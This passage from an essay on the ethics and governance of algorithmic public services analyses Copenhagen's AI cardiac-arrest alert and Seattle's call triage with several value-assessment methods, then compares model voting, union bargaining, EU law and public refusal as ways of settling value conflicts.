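The group called eight of the nine conflicts "true dilemmas", meaning that any system built for this purpose would face them, but that seems too many. The model does badly with callers who speak little Danish, and the group itself recommended training it on a wider range of calls, which could make it both fairer and more accurate. The conflict with privacy is better founded, because somebody has to record and share those extra calls. According to *Artificial Intelligence & Emergency services*, a page from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), the partners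 had data privacy problems and trouble getting recordings when Corti tried its technology in France and Italy.

The assessment is most useful on why dispatchers did not act on the alert, a question the trial raised but could not answer. The group suggested that dispatchers might not trust the alert, that its design might not convey urgency, or that false alarms had worn them out. The trial's figures are evidence against the last explanation. Dispatchers saw 2,581 alerts in 16 months, or about two and a half per dispatcher per month, while the sepsis alert at Duke appeared 100 times a day. Distrust is more plausible. The service had introduced the alert in hour-long training sessions at four staff meetings, and a dispatcher who sees only a handful of alerts, mostly false, has little chance to learn when to believe them.

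Zicari and colleagues made five preliminary recommendations:

- show dispatchers what prompted an alert, such as the words that counted most
- train the model on more varied callers, or warn dispatchers when a call is of a kind it handles badly
- involve patients and callers in redesigning the system
- study how the dispatcher's questions affect the model's accuracy
- ask the authorities whether the software needs certification as a medical device.

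A warning that the caller is not speaking Danish would be the easiest of these to add. Showing the reasons for each alert could also help, since a dispatcher can read "unconscious, blue lips" at a glance, but nobody had tested whether reasons would make dispatchers act. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 paper, still uses the Copenhagen model as its example of a tool without explanations.

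### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have developed value sensitive design since the 1990s, mainly for systems that are still being designed. Designers list the direct stakeholders, who use the system, and the indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. They then use interviews or surveys to find out what each group values, and change the design accordingly.

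In Copenhagen the dispatchers are the direct stakeholders. The indirect ones include patients, callers, ambulance crews and people with other emergencies who are waiting for an ambulance. Z-Inspection's list of actors leaves out this last group, although the experts mentioned them later when they discussed false alarms.

Miller, Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Value Tensions in Design*, added a way to turn such findings into decisions. A "value dam" is a feature that at least a few stakeholders oppose so strongly that the system could fail. A "value flow" is a feature that many would welcome. Designers first avoid the dams, then add as many flows as they can.

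Suppose 50 of the 65 dispatchers would like ambulance crews to tell them whether the patient was in cardiac arrest (a flow), while six would refuse to work with the alert if managers used it to grade them (a dam). The numbers are invented, but both the wish for feedback and the objection to grading are realistic. Dispatchers had no structured feedback from ambulance crews, and the trial's researchers chose not to compare individual dispatchers, partly for fear of losing their cooperation. Feedback might also reduce distrust of the alert, since dispatchers would find out when they had ignored a correct one.

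The method works well for optional features. It works less well when the few who object are objecting to the alert itself, because six dispatchers could then block something that might save patients. Dispatchers are also much easier to survey than the people who will have a cardiac arrest next year, so a designer in a hurry will hear more about what dispatchers oppose (dams) than about what patients would want (flows).

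### The ethical matrix

Ben Mepham, a British bioethicist, devised the ethical matrix in the 1990s to assess food and farming technologies, such as a hormone that makes cows give more milk. The rows of the table are the groups affected, and the columns are three principles: wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. Hanna Gunn and Cathy O'Neil adapted it for AI in *Near-Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix* (2020), with columns for the concerns that a particular system raises. A small matrix for the Copenhagen alert might look like this:

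| | Missed arrests | False alarms | Listening to the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in cardiac arrest | May die without CPR | No direct effect | Cannot consent |
| Danish-speaking caller | May lose a relative | May give CPR to someone who doesn't need it | Does not know |
| Caller who speaks little Danish | Same, and the model misses more | Same | Does not know, and gains less from it |
| Dispatcher | May have to explain ignoring an alert | An interruption in a hard conversation | Managers could use the records for grading |
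| Person waiting for another ambulance | No direct effect | May wait longer | No direct effect |

Splitting the callers into two rows makes it plain that one group gives up as much privacy as the other and gets less for it. The bottom row has a single entry, which makes that entry hard to overlook. For the person in that row, the alert has no benefit to set against the cost. (The same person might have a cardiac arrest next year, of course, and be glad of it.)

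An analyst can fill in a table like this in an afternoon without speaking to any dispatchers, and it will look as complete as one based on months of interviews. The wording of each cell also matters. Corti might replace "an interruption in a hard conversation" with "a prompt to check again", and both descriptions would be accurate. Z-Inspection has several groups work separately before they compare results, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The Z-Inspection paper says in one place that dispatchers helped to design the alert and in another that they had no part in designing the system. Perhaps they advised on the screen display but not on the model. The paper has 40 authors and still leaves this unclear, so an analyst working alone could easily get it wrong.

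### A circle of values

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Stakeholder Value-Based Assessment Framework for Algorithmic Systems*, start from values rather than stakeholders. They arrange the values in a circle, with those that share a motive next to each other and those that tend to conflict on opposite sides. For example, privacy and security are opposite values concerned with openness, and people's control over decisions is opposite fairness and the public interest. The analyst then breaks each value into checkable criteria and brings stakeholders together to negotiate where two criteria cannot both be met.

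For the Copenhagen alert, a privacy criterion might be that the service deletes the model's record of a call within a day. An openness criterion might be that a family can later find out whether an alert appeared and what the dispatcher did about it. The service can't meet both criteria. The trial's researchers had no reason to consider this conflict, because they had all the records they needed. Z-Inspection came close to identifying it by noting that bereaved families may look for someone to hold responsible, but the privacy tension it described concerned the model's accuracy.

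The circle is a good prompt for an analyst who has run out of ideas, but it is less reliable as a guide to any particular system, because values on opposite sides may not conflict. For example, telling callers that software is listening would serve both openness and privacy. A recorded sentence might take only a few seconds, but even that delay matters in a cardiac arrest, so a public announcement would be better.

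### Should dispatchers have to obey?

The methods are easiest to compare on a single decision. Suppose the service is considering a rule requiring dispatchers to treat every alert as a cardiac arrest.

| Method | What an analyst would conclude |
|---|---|
| Z-Inspection | A true dilemma between autonomy and accuracy |
| Value sensitive design | Probably a dam, if some dispatchers strongly object |
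| Ethical matrix | Good for patients in cardiac arrest, bad for people waiting for other ambulances |
| Circle of values | Human control conflicts with the public interest, so the parties should negotiate |

All of this is reasonable, but it doesn't tell the service what to do. Critics of such methods rightly object that mapping a conflict between values doesn't establish how much weight each should get. An official could commission all four analyses, ignore them and adopt the cheapest rule.

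The trial's figures help more with the weighing. If dispatchers in both halves of the trial had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. They would have sent about 28 more ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Most patients die even when the dispatcher recognises the arrest. If recognition raised a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, about three of the 54 patients would be saved, with more than 500 extra ambulances sent for each life saved. Whether that is too many depends mostly on how often all the ambulances are busy, which the service can look up.

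Nobody would think to divide the number of ambulances sent by the number of cardiac arrests without first noticing that other patients need those ambulances. The trial's main outcome did not account for these patients. Its researchers calculated the number of extra dispatches but did not estimate how much longer anyone would wait. With an ethical matrix drawn up in 2017, they could have added waiting times to the trial's outcomes with almost no extra effort. This is the best argument for mapping, and it implies that analysts should do it before a trial rather than after the system is in use, as they did in Copenhagen.

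Mapping a conflict can also reveal a way to avoid much of it. The service could require dispatchers to ask again, after each alert, whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and leave the decision to them. Asking takes seconds and doesn't require sending an ambulance. Zicari and colleagues report that dispatchers in the trial had received this instruction. It would help to know how often they followed it, because the 22 missed arrests might call for better training rather than a stricter rule.

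### Do assessments change what operators do?

Zicari and colleagues concede that they cannot make an operator follow their advice, though they expect one that volunteers for an assessment to be open to change. They report no changes that the Copenhagen service made because of the assessment, and they left their final recommendations for later.

The question has become more pressing as call centres adopt AI. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 per cent of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating it. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Seattle, where Corti's software has monitored all emergency medical calls since December 2023. The software serves a different purpose there than in Copenhagen. When it classifies a problem as minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance at once. Michael Sayre, the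 fire department's medical director, was a co-author of the Copenhagen trial.

A 2019 memo warned the department that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, but nobody acted on it before live use started, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The Copenhagen assessment published a similar concern about accents in 2021. Seattle also has an ordinance that requires a review of surveillance technology, but the department did not consider the software surveillance because it neither stores the audio nor identifies callers, as The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* reports.

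The department can reasonably say that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. A nurse line can also free ambulances for people who need them more. But Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, found that the department had no figures on whether callers were better or worse off. It could say only that transfers to the nurse line had risen by 32 per cent, though Sayre had earlier put the increase at 50. Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but they did not. Callers on the nurse line may wait hours for an ambulance, and the city does not track those waits. When a council member raised this later in 2026, the department replied that tracking them was up to the ambulance contractor, according to FireRescue1. An analyst drawing up an ethical matrix for Seattle would therefore lack the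 data to fill in one of its most important cells.

The newspaper's questions led to more change than the memo had. The department promised to be open about its use of AI and put its next project, note-taking software for firefighters, through the city's full review. The mayor's office said it would develop a way to reassess AI uses the city had already authorised. By November 2026, experts were calling on the department to suspend the live prompts until it had completed a public evaluation.

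One city is weak evidence, and it is probably biased towards cases where warnings failed, because a project that an official quietly drops after reading a warning doesn't make the news. Still, the contrast with Amsterdam suggests that an assessment is more likely to stop a system if the operator has said in advance which result would lead it to stop. Amsterdam had chosen a measure of fairness before it tested its welfare model, and it gave up the model when the pilot went badly. Copenhagen's service went ahead although its trial had found no significant benefit, and Seattle's department had set no measure of success that its system could fail to meet.

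## Who decides when values conflict: votes, bargaining, law and refusal

Copenhagen's ambulance service and Seattle's fire department could ignore the warnings they received because the decision was theirs. In many public systems, however, whoever is writing the software settles conflicts of values as they come up, and the conflicts never reach the operator's management.

Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 people who had worked on automated systems for Dutch public services, nearly all of them in social security. They counted 189 mentions of developers, 107 of the people who use the results, 92 of policy-makers, and 22 of the citizens or organisations the system affects. A manager relied on the technical staff to say when error rates and bias were acceptable. One developer said that the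 municipality had some input, but that two people on the development team chose the measures for judging the model. That leaves two developers with a lot of responsibility, since the choice of measure can determine who counts as unfairly treated, as it did in Amsterdam.

The study counts mentions, which are only a rough guide to power, and it interviewed no citizens. But practitioners have little reason to understate how much they consult the public, so their report that citizens are largely absent is believable.

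This matters because developers may not reliably act on good values. *Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence* (Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt, 2025) surveyed 185 healthcare AI developers. In one scenario, a customer finds that an algorithm works less well for an ethnic minority. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to spend the next month warning other customers, pausing the software to investigate, or designing a marketing strategy around its strengths. Those who cared more about a value were only slightly more inclined to act on it. Each extra point on a 0-to-5 scale of how much they cared went with a likelihood rating about 2.5 points higher. The employer's expectations mattered about as much. Developers who rated their employer's expectation of an action at 90 out of 100 rated their own likelihood of taking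 it about five points higher than those who rated the expectation at 40.

Tovmasyan and colleagues expected the more deeply held value to prevail when two conflicted, but found no evidence that it did. The survey measured intentions rather than actions. Its average respondent was 27 with about two years in the job, so senior developers might answer differently. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea that hiring ethical developers is enough, since their employers would also shape what they do.

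### Models that vote

The most detailed attempt to share these decisions comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as pantries and shelters. On a busy day each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations, and a fifth of the organisations were getting 70 per cent of the food. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the neediest people may go without.

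Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year working with the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, one perhaps closer and the other in a poorer area, and said which should get the donation. A program then estimated how much weight that person gave to travel time, poverty, the date of the last donation and a few other facts. The result was a personal scoring rule:

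score of an organisation = sum of (weight the person gives a fact × the organisation's value for that fact)

Fifteen participants also wrote a rule by hand, and ten of them preferred the one the program had learned. When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The system combines the rankings by Borda count, which gives an organisation more points the higher each model ranks it. A dispatcher then chooses from the top 12.

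Suppose three organisations could receive a donation. A is nearby, C is far away in the poorest district, and B is between them in both distance and poverty. Being ranked first earns an organisation two points, second earns one, and third earns none.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | A | B | C |
| Recipients | C | B | A |
| Donors | B | A | C |

If the three groups count equally, A gets three points, B four and C two, so B wins. If the recipients' vote counts *w* times as much as each of the others, A still has three points, but B has 3 + *w* and C has 2*w*, so C wins once *w* is greater than three. People who disagreed about where to send the food can therefore have the same argument about how much each group's vote should count.

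The charity's participants disagreed with equal weighting. All but one thought a group's vote should depend on its role, and on average they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. They reasoned that staff run the operation and know most about it. Even the donors put donors last or joint last. Only three staff members took part, so each of their models had about five times the vote of a recipient organisation's. With these weights, if staff vote as a bloc in the example above, their first choice wins, whatever it is.

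### What the vote achieved

The researchers ran the combined models on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the results with what dispatchers had actually done.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |

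The models sent food to poorer places and over shorter distances than the dispatchers did, so the feared trade-off did not appear. This was partly because the dispatchers' choices were easy to improve on. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) had reported that food often went to organisations the coordinator happened to remember, or that were known to pick up the phone. Any rule that took every organisation into account might have done better. The test did not include a rule written by staff alone, so it is unclear how much the voting contributed. It was also a simulation, in which no volunteer could turn down a trip.

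Later work suggests that in this charity the voting rule hardly mattered. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, combined 19 participants' models in five ways, including the Borda count and a simple average. All five did about equally well, because the participants wanted similar things. To pass the test, the collective ranking had to match each participant's preferences in at least one in 19 paired comparisons, equal to each person's share of the electorate. That is a low bar, since a random ranking agrees with anyone half the time. The published figures imply that the worst-served participant agreed with the result on a little under 60 per cent of comparisons.

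The voting rule matters much more when people are sharply divided. If 60 voters always put poverty first, 40 always put distance first, and the two groups rank every set of organisations in opposite orders, the Borda count will follow the 60 on every donation and the other 40 will never get their way. When Baharav and colleagues picked out small groups of voters who disagreed strongly, the Borda count often gave some of them less than their proportional share. A modified version, which reduces people's voting power as they get what they want, did much better.

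The Borda count can also reward lying. If the volunteers in the example had a weight of 1.1 instead of 1, B would still win an honest vote, but if they falsely ranked B last, A would win with 3.2 points to C's 3.1 and B's 3. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody could exploit this in practice, because each person's model votes on many donations that the person cannot foresee. This seems right for a single volunteer, though they had not tested it in live use. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that some rules never reward a false report, including one that picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. If the charity drew a new name for each donation, the minority of 40 would get its way 40 per cent of the time, but few charities would want to tell a hungry family that it lost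 a donation because of a random draw.

### Whose preferences, and asked how?

The people who eat the food did not vote, and the staff of pantries and shelters represented them instead. The charity had no contact details for these clients, and Lee and colleagues thought the clients knew too little about the delivery service to weigh its effects on everyone else. The researchers planned to include them in later work. Nearly all the participants were white, and those who answered a survey had an average household income of $65,700.

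Even the people who did vote did not have a single set of preferences that a program could find. When one staff member wrote a rule by hand, she gave most weight to poverty and income. When she compared pairs of organisations, she thought about the day's deliveries and favoured short trips. She chose the model based on her comparisons, saying that travel time mattered more in practice. If researchers had used only her handwritten rule, they would have recorded a different vote.

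Taking part changed some people's minds about each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about driving time, but some did not. Eight participants became more sympathetic to the charity, four of them because they had seen how hard the choices were. One volunteer trusted it less because she had learned how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

SIGCHI, an association of researchers who study how people use computers, chooses student volunteers for its conferences with a weighted lottery. Park, Karahalios and colleagues (2022), in *Power Distribution and Conflicts in Designing, Using, and Maintaining Algorithmic Socio-Technical Systems*, interviewed 24 members of that community and asked them to help design the algorithm. The members reached no clear consensus on which values it should prioritise, or even on what counts as a value. They saw the algorithm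 as a check on the organisers, although the organisers adjust its results. They suggested that organisers explain why they made a choice, as well as how the selection works. This is sensible advice, because people who can't agree on a formula can still recognise a bad reason for a decision.

Voting also gives power to whoever writes the list of options. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes this objection to San Francisco's school assignment system, in which families rank schools and an algorithm allocates the places. The ranking gives families no way to challenge the algorithm or the inequalities between schools, and the paper calls the result a "facade of democracy". The charity's participants had more say, since the researchers took the list of facts from interviews with the people involved, but nobody could vote to keep the old system.

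Model voting has not spread far since. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) cites the charity's method as one possible way to govern AI that many people helped build, but its researchers assembled and ran their systems centrally.

### Bargaining

Unlike these voters, a union can stop work. Video-game performers in the United States went on strike for more than ten months, largely over AI. The agreement that members of their union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified in July 2025 requires companies to get a performer's consent before using a digital replica of them. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike. The software in this dispute copies people and does not make decisions about them, but the agreement shows how much a group can win if an employer can't easily do without its members.

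Agreements can also be enforced, though sometimes only after the AI is in use. A 2024 contract required the news site Politico to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect journalists' work, and to have humans oversee AI used for news. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract with two AI products already in use.

Bargaining leaves out some of the people it affects. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports. The contract protects their jobs, but importers and their customers may pay higher shipping costs as a result. Not everyone can bargain, either. Few long-haul truckers have a union, most ride-hail drivers are legally independent contractors, and benefit applicants have no labour to withdraw.

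German law gives employees a stronger position without a strike. An employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A German works council could therefore have delayed cameras like those in Amazon's vans until the company negotiated over how it would use the scores.

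### Duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess who is entitled to public benefits and systems that sort emergency calls. The duty also covers private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

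The operator has to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work. It must then notify a regulator of the results. It does not have to consult the affected people. The Act's preamble says only that operators could involve those people's representatives where appropriate, so a city could meet the duty with a document that its own staff wrote.

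Employers have a separate duty to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the Act itself gives workers no right to refuse the system.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds described here. Even on the original timetable, operators would have had only four months' experience with the duties by now, too little to show whether the assessments change anything.

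The EU's directive on platform work goes further for people who find work through an app, and much of it covers the self-employed too. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. At least every two years, it must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Larger platforms must pay for an expert to help the representatives, who would gain little from being consulted if they could not follow the documents.

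These rules would have helped the ride-hail driver whose account someone else had used, but they do nothing for passengers. They also depend on workers having representatives, and people who rarely meet their colleagues may find it hard to elect any.

### Refusing a system outright

These procedures mostly govern how an operator uses a system, but residents of St. Paul, Minnesota, objected to having one at all. The city, the county and the public schools had agreed to use pupils' information to predict which children were at high risk of juvenile delinquency. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that they did so without engaging the public. Opponents called the plan the "Cradle to Prison" algorithm and feared, among other things, that it would be biased against children of colour. The authorities dropped the plan after the outcry.

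This happened before the system was in use, so the system harmed no child, but nobody knows how the model would have performed. Better evidence might not have changed many minds, because even an accurate forecast can hurt a child if teachers or police start to treat the child as a future offender, and because families had given the schools this information for their children's education.

One argument for giving affected people a formal veto is that many of them cannot leave. Smith and colleagues describe how newcomers to Wikipedia left in large numbers when automated tools rudely undid their first edits. Their departure hurt the encyclopedia, so its community had a reason to improve the tools. Pupils and welfare applicants cannot leave, and their unhappiness may not harm the agency at all.

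A veto would also make consultation harder to fake. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe meaningful participation as a series of steps: people must first be informed, then be free to consent or refuse, and then have the power to shape the result. They cite a review of projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. By that standard, Amsterdam's Participation Council only reached the first step, since the city carried on after the council had asked it to stop. Some of the practitioners Dankloff and colleagues interviewed were impatient with citizens' objections, and one complained that a group had given "more of a general no to technology" instead of asking a targeted question. But if people think a system should not exist, a general no clearly answers the question that matters most to them.

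The first argument against a veto is that a small panel may not represent everyone affected. Volunteers tend to have free time and strong views. A parent who lost a child to foster care has more reason to attend than one whose child was protected by an investigation, and the protected child can't attend.

A veto can also hurt people whom the system would have helped. Lee and colleagues mention software for setting school start times in Boston. Policymakers had hoped it would reduce racial disparities, but the city did not adopt it after the community objected. The objectors may have had good reasons, since the designers had overlooked constraints on families' lives, but the disparities remained. Refusal always leaves some existing arrangement in place, and in Amsterdam the caseworkers' decisions were also biased. Sometimes a system of some kind is unavoidable. Somebody has to decide who gets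 each liver, so the patient charities in the liver scheme's consultation asked for a different formula.

### Between a vote and a veto

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose combining the two by choosing the policy with the largest total benefit among those that keep each person's or group's loss below a set limit. Suppose a city is considering two new rules. The table shows how much each group would gain or lose compared with the present rule.

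| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Rule Y | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Present rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no limit on losses, the city would choose X. If no group may lose more than three points, it would choose Y. If no group may lose anything, it would keep the present rule, which is the same as giving each group a veto. The dispute over whether to allow a veto then becomes a dispute over how much one group may lose for another's benefit.

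The baseline for measuring benefits matters as much as the limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure benefits against choosing at random, whereas anyone defending a veto would probably use the present system. Using the present system as the baseline protects people from new harms but not from those they already suffer. The Wojtowicz method also assumes that everyone's gains and losses can be measured on one scale, which value pluralists deny. A city could use the method to compare waiting times, but could hardly use it to decide how many days of delay in receiving a benefit are as bad as an unannounced home visit.

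A simpler compromise would let a panel of affected people delay a project until elected councillors had answered the panel's objections and voted in public. The councillors could still overrule the panel. This resembles the German arrangement, in which a refusal leads to negotiation and then to a decision by someone else.

### Who gains power

| Procedure | Who gains power | Who may be left out | Evidence that it changes decisions |
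|---|---|---|---|
| No special procedure | Developers and their employers | Citizens | None needed, since this is the default |
| Model voting | Participants, and whoever sets the weights | People the organisers cannot reach | Better results on past donations |
| Union bargaining | Workers who can strike | Customers and non-members | Binding terms, and an arbitrator's ruling |
| EU duties | Regulators and workers' representatives | Benefit applicants, whom operators need not consult | Too early to tell |
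| Public refusal | People who can organise a protest | People the system would have helped | Authorities dropped plans in St. Paul and Boston |

The procedures with the clearest effects worked because people could withhold something the other side needed, either their work or their political support. Their success therefore depends on how well organised a group is, which is a poor measure of how much the group stands to lose. Model voting can include people without this bargaining power if somebody invites them, but its results come from a charity whose participants already agreed on most things.

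An operator can also use more than one of these procedures, since they can settle different questions. A vote on how much weight to give distance and poverty makes sense once people have accepted that software should rank the recipients. If they haven't, the vote will look like a way to avoid asking them whether it should. Amsterdam's Participation Council gave its advice about three years after the city started designing the welfare check, when agreeing with the council would have meant losing a lot of work.

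Finding affected people is easier for public agencies than it was for the food charity. A benefits office already has every applicant's address, so before any developer starts work, it could draw 50 names at random, pay those people for their time, and ask them whether they want the system at all.
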